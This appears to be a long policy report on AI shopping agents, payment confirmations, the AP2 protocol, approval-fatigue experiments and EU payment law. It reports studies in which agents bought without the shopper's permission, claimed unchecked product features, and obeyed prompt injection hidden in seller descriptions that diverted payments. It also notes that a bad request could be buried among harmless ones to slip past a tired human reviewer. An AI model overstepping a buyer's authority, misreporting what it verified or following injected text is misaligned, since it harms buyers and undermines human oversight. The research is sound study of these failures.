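Merchants want higher conversion, but they also want to run the checkout themselves. The app that Walmart introduced inside ChatGPT in March 2026 includes its own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments. According to Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*, shoppers now complete their purchases on the retailer's own website, which gives merchants more oversight of the checkout. It also means that a person sees the basket again, although nobody made the change for that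 reason. Some retailers still see promise in checkout inside the chat, and Axios reported that Gap was trying it.

### ChatGPT Wallet asks for more than Instant Checkout did

In June 2026 Visa connected its network to ChatGPT, which could let an agent buy from any merchant that accepts Visa. Earlier attempts had covered one retailer or a small group. Ortutay and Sweet report that Visa promised spending limits, approved merchants and "required approval steps".

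OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet that November with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Users approve each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, which is stronger proof of who is approving than pressing a buy button. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

The extra fingerprint check costs OpenAI little for now, because it takes no cut of purchases and so loses no fee when a buyer gives up at that step. OpenAI also offers the wallet only to US Pro subscribers, who are probably more patient with new software than most shoppers.

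When OpenAI lets people delegate purchases entirely, buyers would set "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods", according to the statement Steele quotes. They would still use a fingerprint, but to approve those limits before the agent had chosen anything.

### How AP2's signed mandates work

Google published the first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 uses two signed records. A checkout mandate specifies what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate specifies how much the agent may pay and with which card, and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the company that holds the card details, usually a wallet provider.

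When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to the items and the price. The buyer reviews the basket on a secure screen and approves it with a fingerprint or similar check. This approval signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the basket. If anybody changes the price or the item afterwards, the code no longer matches.

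The first version of AP2 described purchases made while the buyer is absent, but the published plan left support for them until version 1 or later. Version 0.2 already supported them by May 2026, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, an unofficial guide.

Suppose a buyer wants a particular road-running shoe that costs $140, and tells the agent to buy it when the price falls below $120. Under version 0.2, the purchase would go like this:

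1. The agent drafts the two mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable product codes (the shoe in blue or grey, in the buyer's size), a quantity of one, and two shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of $119.99, the card and an expiry date.
2. The agent repeats back what it understood, and the secure screen shows the limits. The buyer approves them with a fingerprint and leaves. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
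3. Three days later, one shop cuts the price to $115. Delivery costs $6, which makes the total $121. The limit applies to the whole payment, so the agent has to keep waiting.
4. The price drops to $112, for a total of $118. The shop signs the basket. The agent then completes both mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks the amount, card and date against the buyer's limits and returns a payment token.
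6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed, and that the product and the shop are on the buyer's lists.
7. The shop's processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and requests payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, and the agent can't use the same mandates for a second pair.

The buyer confirms nothing after the second step unless they are brought back into the purchase. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either the shop or the wallet can bring them back by returning an error.

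One advantage of two mandates is that the shop doesn't normally see the price limit. If it did, it could cut the price to $119.99 and no further.

### What a mandate leaves to the agent and the merchant

AP2 can limit purchases to particular shops, products, amounts, dates and cards, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. A mandate for repeated purchases can also set a total budget. For example, a shopper could allow up to ten weekly grocery orders of at most $80 each, with a total budget of $700. A total budget would close the gap in Amazon's old $20 password threshold, which didn't cap total spending. But AP2 doesn't require any particular limit, so the agent's provider can decide which ones to offer and which to leave blank.

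Product codes are precise, but an agent can still choose the wrong one. If it misreads the request and puts a trail shoe on the list, every later check will pass, because the shop and the wallet compare the order with that list. The buyer can catch the mistake only by noticing it on the screen at the start. Developers can define other kinds of limit, but a shop must treat any it doesn't recognise as failed.

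A buyer who makes a vaguer request is more likely to be consulted again before the purchase, though the merchant often decides whether to ask. The first version of AP2 gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. The merchant has three kinds of seat that fit, and it can ask the buyer to choose or sell the cheapest. AP2 says merchants may "balance transaction conversion rates with returns/user dissatisfaction" when they decide, which is much the same way they weigh any other confirmation.

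The signature on a mandate may also come from a company with an interest in the sale. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the buyer approves the mandate by signing it with a digital credential from an independent issuer. In the other, the agent's provider shows the confirmation screen, collects the buyer's approval and signs the mandate with its own key, which the agent must not be able to access. The merchant still has to trust the provider that a person saw the screen, and the provider may earn more when fewer people stop to read it.

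In a dispute, the signed limits, basket and receipts are good evidence of what the buyer approved and what the shop sold. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how others can obtain them. The records are also only as reliable as the software that checks them. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three agentic commerce platforms, and says weak checks in the payment process allowed attacks regardless of which AI model ran the agent.

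Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the rest of the shopping process, such as product information and loyalty accounts, and can use AP2 for approvals. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the agent's platform to produce both mandates. Once the platform and the merchant have agreed to use AP2, the merchant must refuse any order without a signed mandate. An agent therefore can't skip the signature to save time, but a signature on limits set weeks earlier is enough.

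### The card networks' programmes and EMVCo's plan

Ordinary practice is far from the AP2 example, according to Mastercard's playbook. An agent can watch for a price drop today, but when the price falls, it notifies the shopper, who "must return to complete the purchase". When the shopper is present, they confirm immediately before checkout.

Each network also has its own way of identifying agents and recording what people asked them to do. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol requires agents to sign their requests and indicate whether they are browsing or trying to pay. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a record of the buyer's approval that merchants and issuers can check independently. American Express has a kit for developers of registered agents, and ChatGPT Wallet is the first product to use its programme, according to Newsroom America.

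These programmes mostly show merchants and banks who is buying and with what permission. For agents without a network's credentials, Mastercard suggests stricter checks, including an account log-in, a confirmation by email or text message, and a spending limit.

EMVCo, the standards body behind 3-D Secure, wants to make records of consent work across the card system. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on 2 October that EMVCo was developing a framework called Intent Services. Companies could use it to register what a consumer had authorised, refer to that record in a payment, and retrieve and manage the record before, during and after the transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and a marker showing that an agent took part in a payment.

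For the delayed shoe purchase, the agent's provider might register the instruction "this shoe, under $120, until the end of the month". The payment message would include a reference to that record. The buyer's bank could look up the record, see that $118 was within the limit, and approve the payment. If the buyer later disputed the charge, the bank and the shop would see the same instruction. Today they don't routinely exchange this information.

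The framework could lead to fewer confirmations or better-targeted ones. An issuer that can read the buyer's instruction would have another reason to let a payment through without a challenge, as with the purchase data in 3-D Secure. The issuer could also use the instruction to stop an order for $180 that an ordinary fraud check would have missed. The proposal is about sharing the instruction, so how often buyers confirm would still depend on the issuers, merchants and agent providers that use it.

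### Amazon and Meta

Amazon has gone further than the others in removing confirmations from a product people can use. In April 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, in which its agent orders from another brand's website after the shopper confirms the details in Amazon's app. In November 2025 it added automatic buying to its shopping assistant, Rufus. The shopper sets a target price for an item on Amazon, and when the price falls to that target, Rufus orders it with the shopper's default card and address, without asking the shopper to confirm the purchase then.

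The risk is smaller than with an agent that searches the whole web, because the shopper has already picked the exact item and knows Amazon. This is nearly the same delayed purchase as in the AP2 example, but Amazon can complete it without signed mandates because it runs the assistant and the checkout and stores the card itself.

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, inside the chat, shoppers can buy only products in Meta's catalogue. Muse also searches at most three web stores per request, so even a shopper who approves every basket may be choosing from a short list.

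### How much people buy through agents

Meta says shopping is the most common use of Muse and that purchases average more than $200. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, found a similar average of $219 over the 90 days to 24 November, when Muse placed 45% of the agent orders Forter detected and accounted for 43% of the spending (Faisal (2026), in *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*). These shares imply an average order of about $229 across all agents.

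*Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse's share reached 53% in the week of Black Friday and that the app had passed 20 million downloads. Agent orders were 115 times the level of a year earlier, but that level was almost certainly very low, since hardly any agent could complete a purchase in November 2025. Forter's data also covers only its own customers' shops, so these figures are a better guide to growth than to the size of the market.

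The average agent order of $229 is more than double the roughly $100 that Forter gives for a direct purchase. According to Mastercard's playbook, full automation suits repeat purchases and low-value items, while a person should verify purchases that need more thought. People seem to use agents mainly for the second kind, although a few very expensive orders could be raising the average. A confirmation tap takes as long for a $229 order as for a $10 one, so buyers have more reason to tolerate it on the larger order.

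Many people also say they want to approve purchases themselves. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will do once a product is familiar, though. Muse's early popularity shows that millions of people have tried a shopping agent despite widespread distrust.

### Whether confirmations have disappeared

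| Date | Change | What the buyer has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches Instant Checkout | Each purchase |
| September 2025 | Google publishes AP2, initially for buyers who are present | Each purchase |
| November 2025 | Amazon adds automatic buying to Rufus | A target price |
| March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws Instant Checkout | Each purchase, usually at the merchant's own checkout |
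| By May 2026 | AP2 adds purchases in the buyer's absence | A set of limits |
| June 2026 | Visa connects its network to ChatGPT | Each purchase, during the test phase |
| September 2026 | Meta launches Muse | Unclear |
| November 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase, with a fingerprint or face scan |

Commercial pressure has removed few confirmations so far, at least from the products whose rules are clear. OpenAI has moved toward requiring more confirmation. Some companies are keeping agents out altogether, so customers have to make purchases themselves. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon blocked Muse soon after its launch.

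The evidence that confirmations are being removed is Amazon's automatic buying and the new version of AP2. Amazon's is a working product, while AP2's rules allow others to build one. Statements by OpenAI, Mastercard and Stripe that people will approve purchases in advance are still predictions. AAIF, whose working group on agentic commerce includes people from Shopify and OpenAI, similarly describes a future purchase that has a signed record, "just not a live checkpoint". The agreement among so many of the companies involved matters because they will design the products.

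Muse places about half of the agent orders that Forter detects. If it doesn't request approval for each one, a large share of agent purchases already go through without a confirmation, which could change this judgement considerably.

This pressure has also had little time to have much effect. OpenAI has no fee to lose, Visa described its approvals as part of a test, and all these companies need to win people's trust first. Amazon had less need to wait. Its customers had been buying with one click for decades, and when it sells its own stock, it keeps the whole margin from a recovered sale and handles any return itself. It could also drop the final confirmation without the agreement of a bank, a rival's agent or another shop.

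## What a confirmation catches: agents' buying errors and people's approval habits

Most agent checkouts still ask the buyer to approve each purchase. That step is worth the lost sales only if agents make mistakes and buyers notice them. In experiments, agents make many mistakes, although newer models no longer make some kinds. People notice fewer mistakes than one might hope, and how many they notice depends heavily on how often the agent asks for approval and what the screen shows.

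### Buying without permission

The most recent of these experiments is in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026). Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan gave 16 AI models a shopper's history, a suitable product and details such as the price, the return policy and what was known about the fit. They then changed one detail at a time, for example by making the sale final. Fifteen people judged the same kinds of cases as if they were the shopper, and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

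The models often bought even when a person had withheld permission for an automatic purchase. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 51%, and the two worst models in 87%.

The instructions explain part of this, because they said that the shopper had delegated the purchase and did not want to be contacted unless truly necessary. When Shimizu and colleagues told the models to buy only if certain, the models held back, often more than people wanted. People also disagreed with each other. Even when every detail was favourable, they withheld permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, so some of these "errors" are purchases that many other people would have been happy with.

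The models bought in only 0.4% of cases when the price was above the shopper's stated limit, but in 89% when the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste. They also bought when important information was missing or contradictory, and in 60% of those purchases the model had itself labelled the evidence as missing or contradictory. A written spending limit therefore seems to work well, and a confirmation that checks only the price would catch very few errors.

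### Choosing the wrong product

Other tests measure whether agents pick the right goods. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, filled a basket with exactly the right items in 30% to 57% of trials, according to *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026). In *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of long shopping tasks, the success rate fell from 51.8% to 27.2% as the number of requirements the shopper left unstated grew.

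Many buying failures come from not checking. *Shopping Companion* (2026) sorts 69 failed GPT-5 runs by cause. In 27, the agent claimed that a product had a feature such as "pet-safe" without confirming it, usually guessing from the product's title. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examines an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and finds that nearly 80% of the model's errors at the "buy now" step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly rejected the item.

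These tests are deliberately hard, and some failures are tasks the agent never finished, so the results don't mean that half of real agent purchases go wrong. Developers have also released stronger models since.

### Biased and manipulated choices

An agent can follow its instructions and still choose badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. This does no harm if the offers are equally good, but it rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for charging less.

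Agents made worse purchases when they had more options. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers whose agents used Claude Sonnet 4 got 65% less value from their purchases.

Some businesses in the simulation also cheated, using fake awards, invented reviews or prompt injection (hiding instructions to the agent in ordinary text, such as a restaurant's description). These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

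In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shop page with eight products in two rows, and shuffled the positions, prices, ratings and badges. All three models favoured the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it, and telling agents to ignore position made little difference. Sellers could exploit such habits. When another AI model rewrote one product's description, that product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model.

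Bansal and colleagues found that search position had hardly any effect on larger models, including two that Allouah and colleagues also tested. The agents in the Bansal study chose among only three identical businesses and could question each one, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

Comparing GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with newer ones shows which weaknesses are disappearing:

| Weakness | GPT-4o | Newer model |
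|---|---|---|
| Misses a slightly cheaper, otherwise identical item | 25% | 9% (GPT-4.1) |
| Misses an item rated 0.1 stars higher | 72% | About 15% (GPT-4.1) |
| Obeys instructions hidden in a seller's text | Often | Almost never (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Accepts the first offer | Up to 100% | Up to 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Buys when a person had withheld permission | 55% | 51% (GPT-5.5) |

The first three have a clear right answer, and newer models do much better on them. They show little or no improvement on the last two, which depend on deciding when to keep looking or stop and ask. Model size also matters. GPT-5-mini bought without permission 74% of the time, against 51% for GPT-5, so a provider that runs a small model to save money may bring back errors that its best model no longer makes.

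A final confirmation can't catch all of these errors. If the agent accepts the first offer, at $138, for shoes that another shop sells for $125, the screen shows the right shoes at a price within the limit, and nothing looks wrong. If the agent guessed from the title that the shoes suit road running, the screen may repeat that guess. But a buyer who dislikes orange will notice at once that the shoes are orange. Confirmations are therefore best at catching purchases that clash with the buyer's taste, which the models in the October experiment mostly ignored.

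### How often people say yes

The best data on approvals come from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's computer and used to ask permission for many of them by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

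A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence of inattention. Partway through each session, the research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

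Anthropic published these results when it replaced most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It had a commercial reason to make the change, because business customers who adopted the check submitted about 25% more code changes. The testers also risked nothing of their own. A shopper about to spend $138 would probably look more carefully, and a picture of a shoe is easier to judge than a line of code.

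The company also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. This figure may be a better guide to shopping approvals because a plan, like a shopping basket, shows what the agent intends to do. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted a small change, but the figure suggests that people read some requests.

People who receive too many requests also turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

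This behaviour is not new. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites security studies from 2010 to 2013, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. The studies also found that how well a warning worked depended heavily on its design.

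### What the screen shows

Hossain and colleagues tested this for AI agents with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 requests involving email, documents or procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in a way that only earlier steps revealed. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send a harmless-looking file that contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

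| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 55% to 24% is large. A shopping agent could do the same by showing the buyer's own words, "road-running shoes under $150", next to "trail shoes, $138". The drawback is the extra 17 seconds, which a merchant that worries about every tap won't welcome. Real buyers would also see bad requests far less than half the time, so they would be less alert than these volunteers.

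*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of payment confirmations. In this experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Two of the seven were purchases: $12 of travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, and about two-thirds of these participants refused each purchase.

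That is far better than 13.6%, perhaps because the session was short and the requests used plain language. A second group answered only 10 requests selected by an AI model, including all seven unrequested actions. This group blocked 54%, so asking less often did not make people more careful, at least over such a short session.

A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Yan could not determine why they approved more than the other groups.

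### Asking about everything, or about the riskiest tenth

Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases and get 20 of them wrong. If buyers must confirm every purchase, they get used to approving and catch only 10% of the errors, or 2. If the agents ask only about the riskiest tenth of purchases, which contains half of the errors, buyers check more carefully and catch 70% of those 10 errors, or 7. These numbers are illustrative.

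The last two rows of the table reuse the earlier assumptions that each order costs $80 and earns the merchant $8, that 5% of buyers give up when asked to confirm, and that an unwanted order does $80 of harm.

| | Confirm everything | Confirm the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 2 | 7 |
| Errors that go through | 18 | 13 |
| Merchant's lost profit | $400 | $40 |
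| Harm prevented | $160 | $560 |

Asking for confirmation of every purchase catches fewer errors than the selective check and costs the merchant ten times as much. That cost exceeds the harm prevented, so the merchant would stop asking about every purchase even if it bore all of that harm. It would keep the selective check if it bore more than about 7% of the harm.

The method for picking risky purchases doesn't have to be very good. Asking about only the chosen tenth of purchases would beat asking about all of them if that tenth contained three of the 20 errors, and a random tenth would contain two on average.

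The result depends much more on how quickly attention fades. Putting the experimental catch rates into the same example gives different answers:

| Source of the catch rates | Caught when confirming everything | Caught in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrative example (10% and 70%) | 2 | 7 |
| Anthropic's testers (5% late in a session, 17% early) | 1 | 1.7 |
| Yan's participants (60% and 54%) | 12 | 5.4 |

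Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, and few people would read 1,000 as carefully. But a household whose agent buys three things a week would take more than six years to reach 1,000. Programmers can face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, so they probably stop reading sooner than an occasional shopper would. As long as agents mostly make infrequent purchases of around $200, confirming each one may catch a good share of the errors. The case for confirming only some purchases gets stronger as agents take over groceries and other routine orders.

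Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar result with a simulated reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse. When the reviewer checked all of a programming agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only 64% of the actions. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it on people. It also suggests that somebody who controls the agent could attack the system by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones.

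Choosing which purchases to check is hard because checks for an unusual shop or amount miss mistakes that look ordinary. Shimizu and colleagues instead had a second, cheaper model read the product information and ask the buyer to confirm if that information didn't settle the buyer's main concern, such as whether the shoes would fit. This stopped every automatic purchase based on missing or conflicting information, with 181 requests instead of the 657 needed to confirm every purchase. The researchers had written those gaps and conflicts into the product descriptions, so real shop pages would be a tougher test.

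The timing of a confirmation also matters, particularly when purchases depend on each other. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on tasks with many steps. The work went 13.5% faster with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, because people caught errors before the agent had built on them, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. An agent booking a holiday could therefore ask about the flight before choosing a hotel, so that an error in the dates doesn't carry over to the hotel booking.

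### The objection that confirmations only move the blame

In the example, 18 errors go through when the buyer is asked to confirm every purchase, and the merchant has a recorded "yes" for each. With selective checks, 13 errors go through, and the buyer approved only three of them. A company that mainly wants protection from disputes may therefore prefer to ask about every purchase, even though this catches fewer errors. In the earlier model, a recorded approval reduces the merchant's share of the harm, which also weakens its reason to prevent the errors.

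In Yan's third group, the agent carried out 148 actions that users hadn't requested, but they had personally approved 133 of them. A provider could point to those approvals and blame the users. European victims of payment scams already face a similar problem when a bank treats their fingerprint as proof of consent. Yan's third group also reported feeling about as much in control as the groups that blocked more actions, so people's satisfaction with a confirmation screen is poor evidence that it protects them.

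Even a screen that buyers barely read leaves a record and gives them a moment to stop, which is the usual argument for keeping it. If the buyer approved road shoes and trail shoes arrive, the record helps the buyer. The screen also stops two of the 20 bad purchases, and some people will use the pause to decide that they don't need the shoes at all. But the record is fair evidence against the buyer only for what the screen made clear. If the screen showed "running shoes, $138" and left out the word "trail", the approval is very weak evidence that the buyer accepted trail shoes.

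A provider could measure whether its confirmation screen works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer misses, much as Anthropic's research firm did. This would annoy paying customers, but a provider could show volunteers a basket with the wrong shoes and publish the share who notice. If only 14% noticed, a bank deciding a dispute would have good reason to give little weight to the buyer's "yes".

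## Public rules for agent payments in Europe, Britain and the United States

Merchants and agent providers can drop a confirmation that reduces their sales unless the law requires it. The European Union is close to replacing much of PSD2 with the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will largely determine when an AI agent in Europe can pay without the user present to confirm. The PSR's definitions don't mention AI agents, so this will depend on rules written for people, shops and banks. Britain is moving away from detailed rules on authentication, while American law mostly settles who pays after a purchase goes wrong.

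### Where the Payment Services Regulation stands

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on the reform in November 2025. The compromise wording appears in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 April. National ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

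The Council then formally adopted its position, probably on 29 October. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, cites the Council's own voting results for that date, with 27 votes in favour and none against. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 5 November. Parliament's committee backed the text again on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December. A late rewrite is unlikely, because the committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's position unchanged.

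The Council also renumbered the articles. SCA is in Article 85 of the April text and Article 91 of the Council's position.

The PSR enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months after that. If the EU publishes it in mid-January 2027, most of the rules will apply from about November 2028. Until then, PSD2 governs agent payments, so companies have nearly two years to build products and form habits under the old wording.

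As soon as the PSR enters into force, a bank will be able to make recurring transfers of varying amounts at a shop's request without SCA each time. The customer must first agree with the shop when and how the amounts can vary, then pass SCA when telling the bank to follow that agreement. A grocer could then collect €62 one week and €81 the next straight from a customer's bank account, much as merchants already do with cards.

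### One overnight purchase, five legal routes

Suppose a buyer in Dublin tells an independent AI agent on Monday evening to buy a particular running shoe when the total falls below €150. At 3 a.m. on Thursday, the agent finds the shoe for €138. The buyer's bank and the shop's bank are both in the EEA, so the SCA rules apply.

| Route | Under PSD2 | Under the PSR |
|---|---|---|
| SCA for this payment | Lawful, but the buyer has to wake up | The same |
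| SCA once, when the buyer enrols the agent | Does not cover Thursday's payment | Compulsory for creating the agent's card token, but still does not cover Thursday's payment |
| Trusted beneficiary | Lawful if the buyer has already listed the shop and the issuer agrees | Depends on the exemptions the EBA writes |
| Low-risk exemption (TRA) | Lawful if the provider's fraud rate is 0.06% or less and nothing looks abnormal | Depends on the exemptions the EBA writes |
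| Merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) | Doubtful, because PSD2 does not define it | Not available, unless the buyer gave the shop itself a mandate |

Under both laws, an order placed on the payer's behalf counts as the payer's, so nobody can avoid the first route by arguing that software placed the order.

The agent can't lawfully pass SCA for the buyer either. Once an agent has a copy of a password, the buyer is no longer the only one who knows it, and both laws require customers to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe. A buyer who gives an agent a banking password and access to text messages could make the checkout work, but would have a weaker claim if a thief later obtained those credentials.

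SCA at enrolment would let a buyer authenticate once, for example with a fingerprint, and leave the agent to make purchases later. This is hard to reconcile with the PSR, which keeps dynamic linking for online payment orders. Dynamic linking ties authentication to a specific amount and payee, and neither is known at enrolment.

The current technical standards allow something close. When a card payment's final amount is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the code can cover the amount the buyer agrees to have blocked. A shop could ask the buyer on Monday to authenticate a block of €150 and then take €138 on Thursday. But this would tie up the buyer's money for three days, and the buyer would have to choose the shop in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of an agent that compares shops.

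The trusted-beneficiary exemption also requires the buyer to choose the shop in advance, so it suits a household that always uses the same grocer better than someone looking for the cheapest shoes.

That leaves the low-risk exemption as the most practical route for an independent agent today. It doesn't require a person to be present. But at €138, only providers with a fraud rate of 0.06% or less may exempt the payment, and the average rate in France is higher. Software that checks for the customer's own phone may also classify a 3 a.m. order from a data centre as abnormal, though this should happen less as issuers learn what an ordinary agent purchase looks like. At €95, a provider with a fraud rate of up to 0.13% could exempt the payment, so the legal need for a check may depend more on the price and the bank than on how well the buyer instructed the agent.

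### Why the agent's order is not merchant-initiated

Berryman (2026), who works in payment authentication, argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* that the PSR prevents an agent provider from treating a payment like Thursday's as an MIT. The paper compares an agent's purchase with each part of the new definition. Providers would find MIT status convenient because no exemption, price limit or fraud ceiling would then apply.

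First, an MIT must not need a specific action by the payer to trigger it. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has triggered the purchase, even if the agent takes three days to complete it. Second, the payee must hold a mandate from the payer, given under an agreement between them. The buyer in Dublin authorised an agent and had no agreement with the shop before Thursday. Finally, the PSR lifts the SCA requirement for these payments only if they happen "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

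The best reply is that the buyer was asleep on Thursday and did nothing. On this view, Monday's instruction resembles signing up for a subscription, and the agent's software is a separate actor whose steps don't count as the payer's involvement. But this reply addresses only part of the definition, and even if a court accepted it, the wrong party would still hold the mandate. The rule that an order placed on the payer's behalf counts as the payer's own also makes it hard to treat the agent as separate from the payer.

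3-D Secure can't settle the question. A merchant can use it to request authentication while the buyer is absent and label the request "other payment". Berryman points out that this label only records what the sender calls the payment, but a court would apply the legal definition.

A buyer can still give a standing mandate to a shop, which could favour retailers that run their own agents. Suppose a shop's assistant offers to send a pair of shoes when the price falls to the buyer's target of €150. The buyer authorises the shop and passes SCA, and the shop later charges the card without further action from the buyer. This appears to meet every part of the definition, and Amazon's automatic buying works this way in the United States. For an independent agent comparing ten shops to get the same treatment, the buyer would have to set up ten mandates, despite approving the same thing in both cases.

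Unlike India's rule for payments that can vary in amount, the definition doesn't require a mandate to state a maximum. Under PSD2, the buyer has eight weeks to ask the bank for a refund if the mandate did not specify the exact amount and the charge was more than the buyer could reasonably have expected. The PSR keeps a refund right for payments that merchants initiate, but makes it unconditional only for direct debits. A shop that charged €300 for a €138 pair of shoes would probably have to give the money back, but this rule would not require a refund from a shop that sent trail shoes at the expected price.

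### Consent in advance

Some law firms read the rules on delegated consent more permissively, and several provisions in the Council of the European Union's text support that reading. A payer can consent to a single payment or a series of payments. The payer and the bank can agree on the form of consent, and the payer can give it through the payee or a payment company. These provisions don't require a person to look at each basket.

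This reading is probably right about consent, but it doesn't remove the need for SCA. The buyer in Dublin can validly agree on Monday to a payment on Thursday, but the bank may still have to authenticate that payment or find an exemption. A careful, signed mandate obtained by an agent provider therefore makes the payment authorised, but doesn't exempt it from SCA.

Advance consent matters most in disputes. Suppose the agent exceeds the limit and pays €180. Under the PSR, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated it without the user's consent, so the buyer could ask the bank for a refund. The bank would normally have to refund the payment by the end of the next business day, unless it had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The bank could argue that the buyer chose the agent and gave it the means to pay, but courts have not settled how much weight to give that argument.

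The bank would have to prove that the buyer authorised the payment. Proof of strong customer authentication (SCA) is not necessarily enough, and the bank must invite the customer to explain what happened before deciding against them. This should make it harder for a bank to treat a fingerprint as conclusive proof of authorisation, as some may do now.

If the bank refunds the €180, it may be able to recover the money. The PSR requires another payment provider or an "intermediary" to compensate the bank if the liability is attributable to them, but it doesn't define "intermediary". If courts included agent providers, a bank could pass the loss to the company whose software made the mistake, which a chargeback can't do. The provider would then bear more of the harm and have more reason to ask before buying.

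Trail shoes at €138 are a different problem, because the buyer agreed to a payment of that size and the shop sent what the agent ordered. European consumer law offers a better remedy here than payment law. Buyers have 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason, and since June 2026 online shops have had to provide a cancellation function on their websites. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, but the buyer may have to pay the return postage.

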